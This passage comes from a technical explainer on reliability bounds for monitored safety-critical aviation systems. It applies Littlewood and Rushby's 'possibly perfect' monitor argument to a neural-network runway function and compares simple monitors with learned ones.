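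The satellite comparison described earlier does not have this weakness. Its limit and the satellite error determine the largest error it accepts, so retraining can change only how often it rejects a position.

### A bound that allows for dependent failures

Littlewood and Rushby's argument about monitors of this kind starts with systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state, such as the two protection systems of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Channel A is complex, and assessors expect it to fail occasionally. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is used.

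Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given occasion, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. One way to understand p_B is to imagine all the programs that the same developers and methods could have produced for this job. It is the share of those programs with at least one dangerous fault. The argument for the runway network (A) and its monitor (B) is:

1. A dangerous error gets through only if the network makes it and the monitor misses it.
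2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so an error can get through only if the network is wrong and the monitor is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect monitor would miss an error. Assume the worst, that it misses every error the network makes. Then P(undetected error) ≤ P(network wrong and monitor imperfect).
4. The monitor's design either contains a dangerous fault or does not, and this is the same on every approach. Learning that it contains one says nothing about whether the network will go wrong on this approach. Therefore

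P(undetected error) ≤ p_A × p_B.

In this result, p_B is the chance that the monitor has any dangerous fault at all. The earlier product, which was wrong by a factor of 50, looks similar but used the share of errors the monitor missed, which was 1%. Step 3 already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails on exactly the approaches where the network fails. No correlation between their failures could be worse, so the bound holds without assuming they are independent.

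Assessors still have to estimate p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the network fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that any such fault causes a failure:

P(undetected error) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

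In Littlewood and Rushby's worked case, C is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻². The bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 occasions. Realistic random testing can support values of p_A down to about 10⁻⁴. For p_B, assessors rely on proofs, reviews and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

Better channels would not improve this result much. If p_A and p_B were each ten times smaller, the bound would still be just over 10⁻⁵, because C would account for most of it. British nuclear assessors do not accept a figure below 10⁻⁵ for common causes. A similar limit would rule out claiming the 10⁻⁹ per hour required for a catastrophic condition.

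Littlewood and Rushby think a monitored aircraft system can do better because its monitor does a different job from the function. The monitor checks a safety property, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway", instead of the function's detailed requirements. They replace C with a failure rate for shared mechanisms such as sensors, which good design can make very small. Engineers have to justify that small rate, so even with the bound they still have to separate the elements in the table of common causes.

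They also present the bound as a mathematical basis for the existing practice of pairing a level A monitor with a level C function.

### False alarms and badly chosen rules

A false alarm does not require an error by the network, so p_A does not reduce its probability. For a monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false alarms by

M₂ + f × p₂,

where M₂ covers shared mechanisms, p₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise a false alarm at all, and f is how often it would do so in that case. The total risk is the rate of undetected errors multiplied by their cost, plus the rate of false alarms multiplied by theirs. If a false alarm would be very harmful, p₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing without a false alarm could show that f is about 10⁻³, and p₂ could then be about 10⁻³ as well. The cost of an unnecessary go-around rises as the aircraft nears the ground.

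A monitor can meet its specification and still make matters worse. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset an electronic data link. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays for a while.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. This rule, which Littlewood and Rushby suggest was meant to prevent false alarms, made the alarm depend on the computers it was supposed to check.

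Neither incident affects the mathematics, because perfection means only that the monitor applies its rule without a critical fault. How well the rule indicates danger varies from case to case, and engineers have to measure it separately.

### Why the bound favours simple monitors

The satellite comparison is a short program, and engineers can prove that it applies its limit correctly, so an assessor could reasonably put the chance that it contains a dangerous fault at one in 1,000. If the network is wrong on one approach in 10,000, the chance that it is wrong and the comparison misses the error is at most one in 10 million per approach, plus an allowance for shared causes and unusually large satellite errors.

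An autoencoder that has missed even one dangerous error is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is

C + p_A × 1,

which is no better than having no monitor. This is true whether the detector misses half of the network's errors or one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in the final tests destroys the claim of perfection and that the developers must replace the channel.

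*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) says a neural network is unlikely to be perfect, because small, deliberate changes to an input can often make the network give a wrong output.

### What a defender of learned monitors can answer

The bound is only an upper limit. A detector that misses half of the network's errors still catches the other half, but the bound leaves out this benefit because step 3 assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing. The team can instead use the miss rate q measured on the network's own errors, as in the earlier failure budget, which does not require claiming that the monitor is perfect. This approach is mathematically sound, but that budget called for 30,000 independent failure cases. By the reasoning of Terrosi and colleagues, the team would also have to measure q again whenever it retrained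 the network.

The requirement of perfection may also be too strict. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that the difference from perfection has no practical importance. That would help a detector that missed almost nothing, but the monitors in the runway experiment missed far more.

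The best reply in defence of a learned monitor is that a simple monitor may be programmed without error and still apply a poor rule, like the detector with four image limits. An assessor who gave that detector credit for its simplicity would be ignoring most of the danger. The satellite comparison also cannot help detect a vehicle on the runway, so a learned monitor that detects half of the vehicles is better than nothing.

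That is a good reason to install the learned monitor, but it does not justify a lower assurance level for the network. To justify one, the team could try to prove a narrower claim, that the detector rejects every image in a stated set, such as the generated haze scenes described earlier. The detector could then count as possibly perfect within that set, and the bound would apply there, but the team could claim nothing for conditions outside it.
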